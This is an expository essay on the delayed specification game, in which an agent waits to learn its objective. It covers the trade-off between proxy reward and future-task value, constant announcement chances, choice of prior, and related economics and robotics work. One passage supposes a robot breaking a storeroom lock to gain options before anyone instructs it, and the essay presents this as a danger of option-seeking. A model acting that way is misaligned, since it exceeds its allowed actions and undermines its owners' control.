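As the discount factor approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as rewards today. The reward the agent earns during a finite wait becomes negligible compared with what it can earn afterward, so only POWER affects which policy is best. Reversible changes also stop mattering. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can go back and forth between two states in one step, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* shows that their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A very patient agent therefore has little reason to avoid moving a chair that it could easily move back, but it still has reason to avoid breaking the vase. However, in this limit two policies count as equally good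 if they leave the agent with the same long-run prospects, even if one of them earns much less during the wait.

If the human announces the objective at step 0, the agent never uses its prefix policy, so any prefix policy will do. If she never announces it, the agent can do no better than maximise the proxy reward, as Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies. For POWER to drop out when $\gamma$ is below 1, the expected discount $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^t]$ must go to zero, which means that an announcement within any fixed number of steps must become very unlikely. Turner and colleagues describe the case with no announcement as the limit in which the expected revelation time goes to infinity, which isn't quite enough. Suppose the announcement comes at step 1 with probability one half and at step $n$ otherwise. The expected time grows without limit as $n$ does, yet the agent still has an even chance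 of hearing its objective at step 1 and should prepare for it.

### Where the caution comes from

The agent only maximises expected reward under the true objective. It leaves the vase alone only because that brings more reward on average. The derivation doesn't assume that the agent dislikes risk or change.

A truly risk-averse agent behaves differently from one that maximises expected reward. Suppose the human will never announce the true objective, and the agent can either stay in a state worth 0 or enter one worth 2 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, depending on that objective. The second state is worth 0.8 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward enters it. A risk-averse agent that judges each option by its worst tenth of cases compares −10 with 0 and stays out.

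*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies of both kinds in 100 random gridworlds, where the agent has to infer the reward from an expert's demonstrations. Even the policy that was optimal for the true reward did poorly on the worst tenth of the reward functions that the demonstrations left possible, because it was not chosen to avoid states whose reward was uncertain. The delayed specification game also has no penalty for uncertainty itself. If the agent will have a choice after the announcement, uncertainty about the objective can even make a state more valuable, as it did when the stakes for the vase tripled.

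The theorem also fixes how much weight the agent should give to its options, because the weights follow from the discount factor and the distribution of the revelation time. Krakovna and colleagues, who had earlier proposed rewarding an agent for its ability to complete future tasks, instead multiplied that reward by a number $\beta$ for the importance of future tasks. They set $\beta$ as high as they could without stopping the agent from completing its current task. Turner says the delayed specification game differs from their approach because it is grounded in expected total reward. The designer must still choose $D$ and $\mathcal{T}$, and a poor choice of either will give the wrong balance.

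The resulting policy may not look cautious. Suppose a robot is shut in a storeroom, but most of the tasks it might receive are elsewhere in the building. It can get out by breaking the lock, and the lock matters under only a few of the objectives in its prior. Its future-task value is then higher outside, so the formula favours breaking the lock before anyone has asked the robot to do anything. This is one reason an agent that seeks options can be dangerous.

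## A constant chance of being told: the problem becomes an ordinary one

The trade-off formula holds for any distribution of the revelation time, but it doesn't show how to find the best prefix policy. In general that policy depends on the time as well as the state, as it does for the cook who expects customers at noon. The problem becomes much simpler if the human has the same chance of speaking at each step until she speaks. Turner and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.9 that the agent then faces an ordinary MDP with a new reward function and a smaller discount factor.

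### From the trade-off to an ordinary MDP

Let $p$ be the probability that the human announces the objective at a given step if she has not already done so. The earliest possible announcement is at step 1. To speak at step $t$, she has to stay silent for $t-1$ steps first, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\mathcal{T}=t) = (1-p)^{t-1}\,p.$$

This is the geometric distribution. Its mean is $1/p$, so with $p = 0.1$ the agent waits ten steps on average.

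A prefix policy's score is the expected proxy reward before the announcement plus the discounted future-task value at the announcement. The proxy reward of the state at step $i$ counts only if the human is still silent after that step, which has probability $(1-p)^i$. The future-task value of the same state counts only if she speaks at exactly step $i$, which has probability $(1-p)^{i-1}p$. Both carry the usual discount $\gamma^i$. Adding up the steps gives

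$$\mathrm{ER}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\bar{R}(s_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} (1-p)^{i-1}\gamma^i \big((1-p)\,\bar{R}(s_i) + p\,V^*_D(s_i)\big)\Big].$$

The inner bracket has the same form at every step, so it can serve as a reward function:

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,V^*_D(s).$$

Now multiply the score by $1-p$ and add $p\,V^*_D(s_0)$. Neither operation changes which policy is best, because $1-p$ is positive and no policy can affect the starting state. The result is

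$$(1-p)\,\mathrm{ER}(\pi) + p\,V^*_D(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \big((1-p)\gamma\big)^i R'(s_i)\Big].$$

The right side is the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary MDP with reward $R'$ and discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. An optimal policy for that MDP is therefore an optimal prefix policy, which is Theorem 2.9. (Turner and colleagues use the same freedom to add constants to rewrite $R'$ as a comparison with a baseline policy.)

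Both changes are simple to interpret. At each step, the announcement arrives with probability $p$, and the agent's prospects are then worth $V^*_D(s)$. Otherwise, the agent earns the proxy reward and keeps waiting. If $\gamma$ is the probability that the run continues after a step, then $(1-p)\gamma$ is the probability that it continues without an announcement.

### Why the agent can ignore the clock

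A finite MDP with a constant discount factor always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The agent in the delayed specification game can use such a policy here because the geometric distribution is memoryless, so the distribution of the remaining wait is the same however long the human has been silent. With $p = 0.1$, the agent expects to wait ten steps at the start, and ten more after thirty steps of silence. If it returns to a state, it faces the same problem as last time.

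No other distribution over whole numbers of steps has this property. It also makes the human's part easy to picture, since she can make a fresh random draw at every step instead of fixing a time in advance.

### The vase and the flowers

A small example shows how $p$ changes the agent's behaviour. A robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. From Start, it can go straight to Broken, where it has reached the far side but broken the vase. It can never leave Broken. Or it can go from Start to Detour, and from there to Goal (the far side, with the vase intact) or Flowers (where it puts flowers in the vase). It can stay in Goal or Flowers, or move between them in one step.

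With probability 0.9, the owner only wants the robot on the far side, and the true reward is 1 per step in Broken or Goal. With probability 0.1, she wants flowers, and the true reward is 1 per step in Flowers. All other rewards are 0. The discount factor is 0.95, so a reward of 1 per step forever is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$, and the same reward starting one step later is worth 19.

| State | Proxy reward | Value if she wants the far side | Value if she wants flowers | Future-task value |
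|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken | 0.9 | 20 | 0 | 18 |
| Detour | 0 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Goal | 0.9 | 20 | 19 | 19.9 |
| Flowers | 0.1 | 19 | 20 | 19.1 |

Take $p = 0.1$. The new discount factor is $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$, and the new rewards are

- Broken: $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 18 = 2.61$
- Detour: $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 19 = 1.90$
- Goal: $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 19.9 = 2.80$
- Flowers: $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 19.1 = 2.00$

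Goal is worth more than Flowers, so a robot that has taken the detour should wait in Goal. Staying there is worth $2.80/(1-0.855) = 19.31$, which makes Detour worth $1.90 + 0.855 \times 19.31 = 18.41$. Staying in Broken is worth $2.61/(1-0.855) = 18$. Detour and Broken are both one step from Start, and the human cannot speak before step 1, so the ordinary discount of $0.95$ applies to that step. The short route scores $0.95 \times 18 = 17.10$ and the detour $0.95 \times 18.41 = 17.49$, so the robot should go round the vase.

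The same calculation for other values of $p$ gives the following scores.

| $p$ | Mean wait (steps) | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 17.10 | 16.55 |
| 0.043 | 23 | 17.10 | 17.10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 17.10 | 17.49 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 17.10 | 17.96 |

The short route is worth the same at any $p$, because nothing the owner says can change what the robot does in Broken. The detour costs the robot one step on the far side, so without an announcement it would be worth only $0.95^2 \times 18 = 16.245$. But it keeps the flowers possible. There is a 10% chance that the owner wants them, and the robot then earns 19 that it would otherwise have missed, so hearing the objective is worth $0.1 \times 19 = 1.9$ at the time. If the announcement comes at step $t$, the detour therefore scores

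$$16.245 + 1.9 \times 0.95^t.$$

This exceeds 17.10 when $0.95^t$, averaged over the possible revelation times, is above 0.45. With a constant chance $p$, the average is

$$\mathbb{E}[0.95^t] = \frac{0.95\,p}{1 - 0.95\,(1-p)},$$

which reaches 0.45 at $p \approx 0.043$. The robot should break the vase if it expects to wait much more than 23 steps for its instructions, even though it knows that it may be ruining the task its owner wants.

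### Small and large values of p

As $p$ approaches 0, the new reward approaches the proxy reward and the new discount factor approaches the old one, so the agent maximises the proxy reward. But $p$ has to be very small for this to happen, because future-task value is a total over the rest of the run, while the proxy reward is for one step. At $p = 0.05$, the proxy reward contributes 0.855 to the robot's new reward in Goal, and future-task value contributes 0.995.

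The robot's choice depends on how $p$ compares with $1-\gamma$, or equivalently how the mean wait compares with the robot's effective planning horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.95, the robot goes round the vase even if the mean wait is about 1,000 steps. With a discount factor below 0.9, it breaks the vase whatever $p$ is, because the future reward from the flowers is discounted too heavily to make up for the lost step.

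As $p$ approaches 1, the announcement almost certainly comes at step 1. The new discount factor goes to 0, and the agent picks the action that leads to the highest future-task value at the next step. The robot therefore chooses Detour (19) over Broken (18), and its score approaches $0.95 \times 19 = 18.05$. If it could hear the objective before its first move, it would average about 18.9, since it could take the short route whenever the owner didn't want flowers.

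Krakovna and colleagues had earlier used a constant chance too, but tied it to the discount factor. Their agent considers a hypothetical future task with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and for certain when the current task ends. Each future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. Turner and colleagues describe this as approximately a special case of Theorem 2.9. I think treating $p$ and $\gamma$ as separate numbers is a fairly clear improvement, because how soon a designer will correct a robot has little to do with how much she values next year's output.

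### Why assume a constant chance?

A designer may know roughly how long a correction will take and nothing else about its timing. Turner and colleagues suggest that she should then use the geometric distribution with that mean, because it has the highest entropy of all distributions over the steps 1, 2, 3 and so on with the same mean. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If $q_t$ is the probability of an announcement at step $t$, the entropy in bits is

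$$-\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t.$$

Suppose the mean wait is two steps. An announcement that always comes at step 2 has an entropy of 0 bits, one that is equally likely at steps 1, 2 and 3 has 1.58 bits, and one that follows the geometric distribution with $p = 0.5$ has 2 bits. Choosing the distribution with the highest entropy adds as little information as possible beyond the mean. By calculus, $\log q_t$ must be a linear function of $t$ at the maximum, so each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, which makes the distribution geometric.

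The argument assumes that the designer knows only the mean, but most designers know more, for instance that nobody will look at the robot before Monday. *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* (2021) points out that a constant chance of stopping implies a particular distribution of stopping times, and that in realistic settings nobody knows this distribution precisely.

The robot's decision can depend on how its waiting time is distributed, even when the mean is the same. Suppose the mean wait is 20 steps. With a constant chance of 0.05 per step, the average discount factor $0.95^t$ is 0.49, so the detour scores 17.17 and the robot spares the vase. If the owner will speak at exactly step 20, the discount factor is 0.36, so the detour scores 16.93 and the robot breaks the vase. The constant chance gives a higher average because early announcements raise it more than late ones lower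 it. With a known deadline, the detour is worthwhile only if the deadline is at most 15 steps away.

A designer who doesn't trust any particular distribution of the stopping time could plan for the worst one. *Graph Planning with Expected Finite Horizon* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2018) covers routes through a network whose links carry rewards, where an adversary picks the distribution of the stopping time from those with a given mean. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that the adversary needs at most two possible stopping times, and that there is an optimal route that always makes the same choice at the same point. When the designer specifies the distribution, sometimes no such route is optimal.

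Of all distributions of the announcement time with a mean of 20 steps, the worst for the robot is a certain announcement at step 20, since any spread would favor the detour. Planning for the worst case would therefore make the robot break the vase. A cautious method has this surprising result because its caution concerns when the announcement comes, and a robot that takes the detour does worse if the benefit comes late.

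### Deadlines and changing chances

When the chance of an announcement varies, the agent has to work backwards. Let $h_k$ be the probability that the human speaks at step $k$ if she has been silent until then, and let $W_k(s)$ be the most the agent can expect from state $s$ at step $k$, just before it finds out whether she speaks. Then

$$W_k(s) = h_k\,V^*_D(s) + (1-h_k)\Big[\bar{R}(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,W_{k+1}(s')\Big].$$

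If the human is certain to have spoken by step $N$, then $h_N = 1$ and $W_N$ is the future-task value. The agent calculates $W_{N-1}$ from that, then $W_{N-2}$, and so on back to the start, recording the best action for each state at each step. If $h_k$ equals $p$ at every step, $W_k$ is the same for all $k$, and the equation becomes that of an ordinary MDP with reward $R'$ and discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$.

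The robot in the vase example makes its only important choice at the start, so that example can't show the effect of time. Suppose instead that a robot can work in a workshop, where it gets a reward of 2 per step under every objective, or stand in a hallway, where it gets none. The hallway leads to the workshop and to ten other rooms, and each move takes one step. The true objective also gives a reward of 10 per step in one of the ten rooms, all equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.95, the future-task value is 190 in the hallway and 182.5 in the workshop. Until it learns the true objective, the robot has no reason to enter any of the ten rooms.

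Being in the hallway gains 7.5 if the announcement comes at that step and loses 2 if it does not. Since the robot can switch between the hallway and the workshop in one step, its current position doesn't restrict where it can be next. It should therefore be in the hallway only when $7.5\,h_k > 2\,(1-h_k)$, that is, whenever the chance of an announcement at that step is above about 21%.

With a constant chance of being told, the robot should spend the whole wait in one place. With a known deadline, it should work for as long as it can and then move into the hallway just in time. If the announcement is equally likely to come at each of steps 1 to 10, the chance that it comes at the current step, if it hasn't come already, rises from 10% at step 1 to 20% at step 6, 25% at step 7 and 100% at step 10. In that case, the robot should work through step 6 and wait in the hallway from step 7 on.

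The chance can also fall with time. Suppose the robot's supervisor is equally likely to be attentive, with a 50% chance of speaking at each step, or distracted, with a 1% chance. At step 1 the overall chance is 25.5%, so the robot should be in the hallway. If she stays silent, she is more likely to be distracted, so the chance at step 2 drops to about 17% and the robot should go to work.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) treats the continuous-time version of this. It assumes an event with a constant but unknown rate and a gamma-distributed belief about that rate, with parameters $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$. After a time $t$ without the event, the expected rate is $\alpha_0/(\beta_0+t)$. The probability that the event has not yet happened then follows a hyperbolic curve instead of an exponential one, and the best policy depends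 on time. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) makes the same connection and notes that the constant discount factor of ordinary reinforcement learning corresponds to complete certainty about the rate.

So a memoryless announcement isn't enough to make the policy independent of time. The agent also has to know $p$.

An agent's policy can depend on time without the agent ever revising its plan. The robot in the workshop can write down its whole schedule at step 0 and will never have a reason to depart from it. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that may depart from its plan, because at each step it re-evaluates the entire future with a new discount factor. With a factor of 0.95 at step 0, it prefers a reward of 110 at step 4 to a reward of 100 at step 3. If the factor falls to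 0.75 at step 1, it prefers the 100 and abandons its plan. In the delayed specification game, the agent maximises a single score throughout, and only the chance of an announcement changes.

### What the solution costs to compute

Theorem 2.9 also matters because POMDPs are hard to solve. Known algorithms can find an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent observes the state only partially. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

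The problem is not easier in general when only the objective is hidden. Fern and Tadepalli proved that helping a person with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete over short finite horizons, even if every action has a predictable effect. Predictable effects reduce the difficulty of general POMDPs to that of NP-complete problems, as Fern and colleagues note, but they don't make this problem easier because the person can still act at random.

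The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The assistant and the person take turns setting variables to true or false, and the assistant tries to make every clause in a list true whatever the person does. The hidden goal is one clause chosen at random from the list, and the assistant earns 1 if that clause is true at the end. Its expected reward is 1 only if it has a strategy that makes all the clauses true, and deciding whether such a strategy exists is known to be PSPACE-complete.

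The assistant in this puzzle learns practically nothing useful about the goal until it is too late to act on it. The same is true in the delayed specification game, so a lack of information can't be what makes the game easy. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that planning with no observations is NP-complete. The important difference is that, in the puzzle, the effect of setting a variable depends on the hidden clause. The assistant must track which clauses its earlier moves have made true, and with 50 clauses there can be up to $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$.

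In the delayed specification game, the objective does not affect how the world changes, and the agent's belief stays at $D$ until the announcement. If the chance of an announcement is constant, the agent therefore faces the same problem each time it is in a given state, however it got there. In a world with 100 states, it has to plan for 100 situations.

If the chance changes over time, each situation has to include the step number. This adds little computation when the deadline is near, but it can add a lot when the deadline is very distant. A deadline of a million steps takes only seven digits to write down, but working back from it takes a million passes. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) that finding the best first action in an MDP with a fixed horizon is EXPTIME-complete if the input gives the horizon in binary. In the worst case, the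 running time grows exponentially with the length of the input.

The reward function $R'$ takes the most computation in Theorem 2.9 because it contains $V^*_D$. To calculate $V^*_D$ exactly, the agent has to solve one MDP for every objective in the prior. This is easy for the vase owner's two objectives but impossible for $10^{400}$ goals, unless the goals have structure that the agent can exploit.

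The agent can instead solve the problem for a random sample of objectives and average the results, but a small sample can miss the objectives that matter. If the robot in the vase example draws 20 objectives from its prior, it has a 12% chance of never drawing the flowers. Broken and Goal then both appear to be worth 20, so the robot breaks the vase whatever $p$ is.

Krakovna and colleagues reduce the computation by learning many value functions together. They use a universal value function approximator, a single model that takes a state and a goal as input and estimates how well the agent can achieve that goal from that state. Training on one goal can improve the model's estimates for others, so the agent doesn't need to solve each task from scratch. But errors in these estimates pass directly into $R'$, and the robot's choice between the two routes at $p = 0.1$ depends on a difference of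 0.39 between scores of about 17.

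## Which future objectives count: choosing the prior

The average of the objectives in the prior $D$ is the proxy reward, which the agent pursues while it waits to learn the true objective. How much those objectives conflict determines how much the agent gains by keeping its options open. Turner and colleagues concede that $D$ is hard to specify in practice. They think existing methods for avoiding side effects are reasonably insensitive to the choice of $D$, but leave the theory of this to later work.

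### The same average with different options

In the vase-and-flowers example, the owner wants the robot on the far side with probability 0.9 and wants flowers with probability 0.1, so the proxy reward is 0.9 per step on the far side and 0.1 per step with the flowers.

Now suppose it is certain that she wants a mixture of the two, and values each step on the far side at 0.9 and each step with the flowers at 0.1. The proxy reward is the same as before in every state, but there is only one possible objective, so an announcement can't teach the robot anything. The future-task value of Goal (the far side, with the vase intact) falls from 19.9 to 18, which is also the value of Broken. The robot should take the short route whatever the chance $p$ of an announcement, whereas with the original prior it should go round the vase if $p$ is above 0.043.

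A designer choosing $D$ therefore has to estimate how good each state is on average and also decide which rewards occur together. She doesn't have to estimate an objective's likelihood and importance separately, because only their product matters. Doubling a reward function doubles its optimal value, so an objective with probability 0.1 and a reward of 1 per step contributes as much to both the proxy reward and the future-task value as one with probability 0.01 and a reward of 10 per step.

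### When the designer writes the reward herself

Designers usually write a reward function for the current task and think about future objectives separately, if at all. If this reward is a guess at the true objective, it can serve as the proxy reward only if it equals the average of $D$. Turner and colleagues assume that the two are equal when they compare their result with attainable utility preservation, where the designer's reward represents her expectation of the true reward.

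A small discrepancy can change what the robot does. Suppose the designer of the vase robot forgets the flowers and writes a reward of 1 per step on the far side instead of 0.9, while the robot still calculates future-task values from the correct prior. The robot then overvalues time on the far side, so it goes round the vase only if $p$ is above 0.052. With $p = 0.05$, it breaks a vase it should have avoided.

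The written reward affects only the wait, so the damage is limited. Suppose it differs from the average by at most $\varepsilon$ in any state. It then misjudges the relative merits of two policies by at most $2\varepsilon$ for each step of the wait, discounted as usual. With a constant chance of an announcement, the policy it leads to falls short of the best one by at most

$$2\varepsilon\, \frac{(1-p)\gamma}{1-(1-p)\gamma}.$$

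For the forgetful designer with $p = 0.05$, this is 1.85. Her actual loss is only about 0.07, on a score of 17.

The scale of the rewards in $D$ relative to the written reward also matters. Doubling the written reward without doubling the rewards in $D$ halves the relative weight the agent gives to keeping its options open, whereas doubling the whole reward function in ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the optimal policy.

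In one situation the written reward doesn't have to be the average of anything. Suppose the current task really is what the owner wants for now, and $D$ describes what she will want next. If $R_w$ is the written reward, the agent's score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R_w(s_0) + \gamma R_w(s_1) + \dots + \gamma^{t-1} R_w(s_{t-1}) + \gamma^t V^*_D(s_t)\Big],$$

and the derivation of the trade-off works exactly as before. This is a different problem from the delayed specification game, in which the true objective counts from the start. It suits a waiter who is clearing one table and doesn't know which comes next. It doesn't suit Alice's robot, whose reward function omits the lava, because that reward function is wrong about the present task as well. If a written reward is neither the average of $D$ nor right for the present, the theorem doesn't show that the resulting policy is optimal, and the designer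 has only the bound.

### Common choices

Krakovna and colleagues defend their uniform prior over goal states by arguing that simple goals cover more complex ones, because an agent that avoids breaking two vases can also perform a task that needs both. They also point out that an older method, which rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting state, amounts to putting all the probability on that state. Once an agent with this prior breaks an egg to make an omelette, it can no longer return to its starting state, so the prior gives it no reason to avoid setting the kitchen on fire.

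Another choice is to draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, as attainable utility preservation often does for its auxiliary goals. A designer with records of past tasks can use those instead.

| Prior | Proxy reward | Which states have high future-task value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probability on the starting state | Positive at the start, 0 elsewhere | Those from which the agent can return | No reason to limit damage once return is impossible |
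| Uniform over goal states | The same everywhere | Those from which the agent can reach many others quickly | Depends on how the designer divides the world into states |
| Independent random reward for each state | The same everywhere | Those from which the agent can choose among many others | The same, though each extra state adds less |
| Frequencies of past tasks | The average over past tasks | Those that make the usual tasks easy | Ignores tasks that have not come up |

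An agent that followed the theorem literally would ignore its current task wherever the proxy reward is flat. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by adding a separate reward for the current task, which fits the waiter's situation.

### How splitting a state changes the answer

A uniform prior is less neutral than it seems, because it depends on what the designer counts as a state. The vase example has five states: Start, Broken, Detour, Goal and Flowers. Suppose each is the target with probability 1/5, and the robot earns 1 per step in the target. As before, being in the target forever is worth 20, and arriving one step later is worth 19. From Broken, the robot can only stay in Broken, so the future-task value is $20/5 = 4$. From Detour, it can earn 19 if the target is Goal, 19 if it is Flowers, and 1 if it is Detour itself, so the value is $39/5 = 7.8$. This is higher than the value from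 Broken, so the robot should go round the vase.

Now suppose the designer distinguishes three arrangements of the broken pieces, and the robot can push the pieces from any arrangement into any other in one step. There are now seven states. The future-task value is $(20 + 19 + 19)/7 \approx 8.3$ from any arrangement and $39/7 \approx 5.6$ for Detour, so the robot should break the vase. Only the designer's description has changed, not the robot's abilities or the owner's wishes. With 100 arrangements, the value is 18.3 from any arrangement and 0.4 for Detour.

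Independent random rewards give the same result. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is $\tfrac23$ at Detour, where the robot can choose between two states, and $\tfrac34$ among three arrangements of the pieces. (With two arrangements, both priors give a tie.)

This is a problem for using an ignorant prior to protect things, because a vase has only one whole state but very many broken ones. The reversal requires that the robot can rearrange the pieces. If they stay where they fall, each arrangement is worth only $20/7 \approx 2.9$ and the robot does not break the vase.

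The owner's real prior doesn't have this problem. She wants either the robot on the far side or flowers, and under both objectives every arrangement of the pieces earns the same reward, so splitting Broken doesn't change any optimal value. Spreading probability over things people might want is therefore safer than spreading it over states of the world, though it requires some knowledge of what people want.

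### When the true objective has probability zero

If the owner wants flowers but the prior gives that objective zero probability, the robot takes the short route, just as it does when a small sample of objectives leaves out the flowers. It then cannot provide them when she asks.

The agent might ignore an announced objective that has zero probability under $D$. If it treats the announcement as evidence, it multiplies the objective's prior probability by the strength of that evidence, so the probability stays zero. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because a solution of the game may respond in any way to an announcement that has probability zero. If $D$ may be wrong, the designer has to require separately that the agent pursue whatever objective the human announces.

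Giving every objective a tiny probability solves the problem of belief but doesn't by itself stop the robot from breaking the vase. With $p = 0.1$, the robot goes around the vase only if the probability of the flowers objective is above about 7%. A probability of 1% is enough only if the owner cares nearly eight times as much about the flowers as about the far side.

The prior $D$ can protect an objective that it doesn't contain. If $D$ gives a 10% chance that the owner wants to use the vase as a doorstop, the robot will keep the vase whole, and she can still put flowers in it. A useful prior therefore has to cover what the true objective depends on, even if it omits the objective itself. Attainable utility preservation relies on this overlap between objectives.

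### Quasi-option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) begins with Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated an uncertain process as deterministic. An example with a dam shows how quasi-option value accounts for this uncertainty.

Suppose an irreversible dam would bring a net benefit of 1 in the first period and either 6 or −4 in the second, with equal probability. The government will learn which before the second period begins. Building now is worth $1 + 1 = 2$ on average, since the average second-period benefit is 1. If the government waits, it will build only if the benefit will be 6, so waiting is worth $\tfrac12 \times 6 = 3$. But a government that didn't account for what it will learn would value waiting at only 1 and would build now.

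The difference between 3 and 1 is the quasi-option value. If $b$ is the second-period benefit, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b, 0)\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[b],\, 0\big).$$

Arrow and Fisher describe it as a reduction in the net benefits of development. Here the government should subtract 2 from the first-period benefit of 1, which leaves −1, so it should wait. The formula has the same form as the one for the value of the announcement to an agent. Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974 and called it the irreversibility effect. Neither result assumes that the decision-maker dislikes risk, though an older idea in economics, called option value, does.

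The argument doesn't always favour leaving things alone. Accumulating pollution may do irreversible damage, but investment in equipment to prevent it may also be irreversible, and economists have found no simple rule for which matters more. A robot that drains its battery by taking a long route to avoid a vase faces the same difficulty, because an empty battery also rules out future tasks.

### Preference for flexibility

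Unlike the government in this example, which knows what it values but is unsure what the dam will do, an agent waiting for its objective knows what its actions will do but is unsure what its owner values. Koopmans (1962) addressed this uncertainty about values in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he describes the paper as an attempt to formalise a present preference for flexibility in future preferences.

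In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied a person who chooses a set of options now, usually called a menu, and picks one option from it later. Someone who books a restaurant on Monday for Friday may prefer a menu with both fish and steak to a menu with only fish or only steak. If she already knew which dish she would want on Friday, she would have no reason to prefer the larger menu to one with only that dish.

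Kreps's result needs two main conditions. A larger menu is never worse than a smaller one contained in it. And if adding some dishes to a menu makes it no better, adding them to a larger version of that menu makes no difference either. A person whose rankings satisfy these conditions behaves as if she had a list of possible future tastes $u_1, u_2, \dots$ and valued each menu $A$ by adding up her best choices from it. Future-task value has the same form:

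$$U(A) = \sum_k \max_{a \in A} u_k(a), \qquad V^*_D(s) = \sum_R D(R)\, \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_R(s).$$

The menu corresponds to the policies available from state $s$, and each taste corresponds to a reward function. Kreps's formula has no separate probabilities because the probabilities are part of the $u_k$.

However, Turner and colleagues start with a prior and derive the value of each state, while Kreps starts with a person's rankings and derives a list of tastes. Kreps's approach suggests a way to find $D$. A designer who can't list every objective she might have may still be able to compare situations in which she could leave the robot, and her comparisons would imply such a list. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, mention that Kreps reinterpreted his theorem in 1992 as a model of unforeseen contingencies, which are events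 that a person leaves room for but can't name. For example, Alice might well have preferred a robot that could still turn back, even though she could not have named the lava.

In Kreps's model, several different lists of tastes can explain the same rankings. Dekel and colleagues obtain a unique list by letting people rank menus of lotteries. Each of a robot's policies already amounts to a lottery over states, because the discounted visits to states add up to 1 when multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Rankings of menus still can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is, but the agent needs only the product of the two. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) combines people's rankings of menus with their later choices from them, which identifies more than the rankings alone. For a robot, the later choices would be the tasks that people request.

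Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, like a dieter who picks a restaurant without desserts. Future-task value, by contrast, never falls when the agent gains an option, because it is defined on the assumption that the agent will use every option to pursue the true objective. Someone who doubts that assumption may reasonably want the agent to have fewer options.

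### Robots that prepare for likely tasks

Roboticists have put a version of the idea into practice. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that receives tasks one at a time in a home that nobody resets. An ordinary planner clears the dining table by moving a plate to the nearest desk, where it gets in the way later. Their planner instead picks the end state $s'$ that completes the current task while minimising

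$$C(s_0, s') + \sum_{\tau} P(\tau)\, C_{\tau}(s'),$$

where the first term is the cost of getting from $s_0$ to $s'$ and $C_\tau(s')$ is the cost of then completing task $\tau$. The sum corresponds to future-task value, with costs instead of rewards and with only one further task. The robot knows its current task for certain, like the waiter. If it has no task yet, the first term disappears and the robot puts its surroundings into the state with the lowest expected cost, which Dhakal and colleagues call preparation.

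Solving every possible task from every candidate state takes too long during operation, so a neural network estimates the expected cost from a graph of places and objects. Its training data, about 50,000 examples, came from solving the tasks in advance in 250 simulated worlds of coloured blocks. Each world had 20 to 25 possible tasks, all equally likely, such as moving one or two blocks to particular regions. The test used 32 worlds, with 100 sequences of ten tasks in each.

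*Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) extended the method to 500 simulated homes and 500 simulated restaurants. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to problems where the exact position of each object matters, such as loading a cabinet or reaching objects that block one another. The table gives the average cost per task, in units that differ between settings.

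| Setting | Ordinary planner | Anticipatory planner | Preparation, then anticipatory planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 827.8 | 785.1 (−5%) | 735.9 (−11%) |
| Homes | 260.1 | 246.1 (−5%) | 154.5 (−41%) |
| Restaurants | 1,139.1 | 780.6 (−31%) | 654.7 (−43%) |
| Objects in the way | 56.1 | 37.8 (−33%) | 9.5 (−83%) |
| Cabinet | 283.2 | 235.8 (−17%) | 219.9 (−22%) |

The last column overstates the benefit of anticipation, because it counts the work of doing the tasks but not of preparing for them. Anticipation saves little in the homes because the tasks only involve putting objects in places and rarely affect one another. It saves much more in the restaurants, where a dirty cup delays the next order. Where objects block one another, preparation tends to arrange them in a ring so that the robot can reach each one without moving the rest. After that, the ordinary planner does just as well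 as the anticipatory one.

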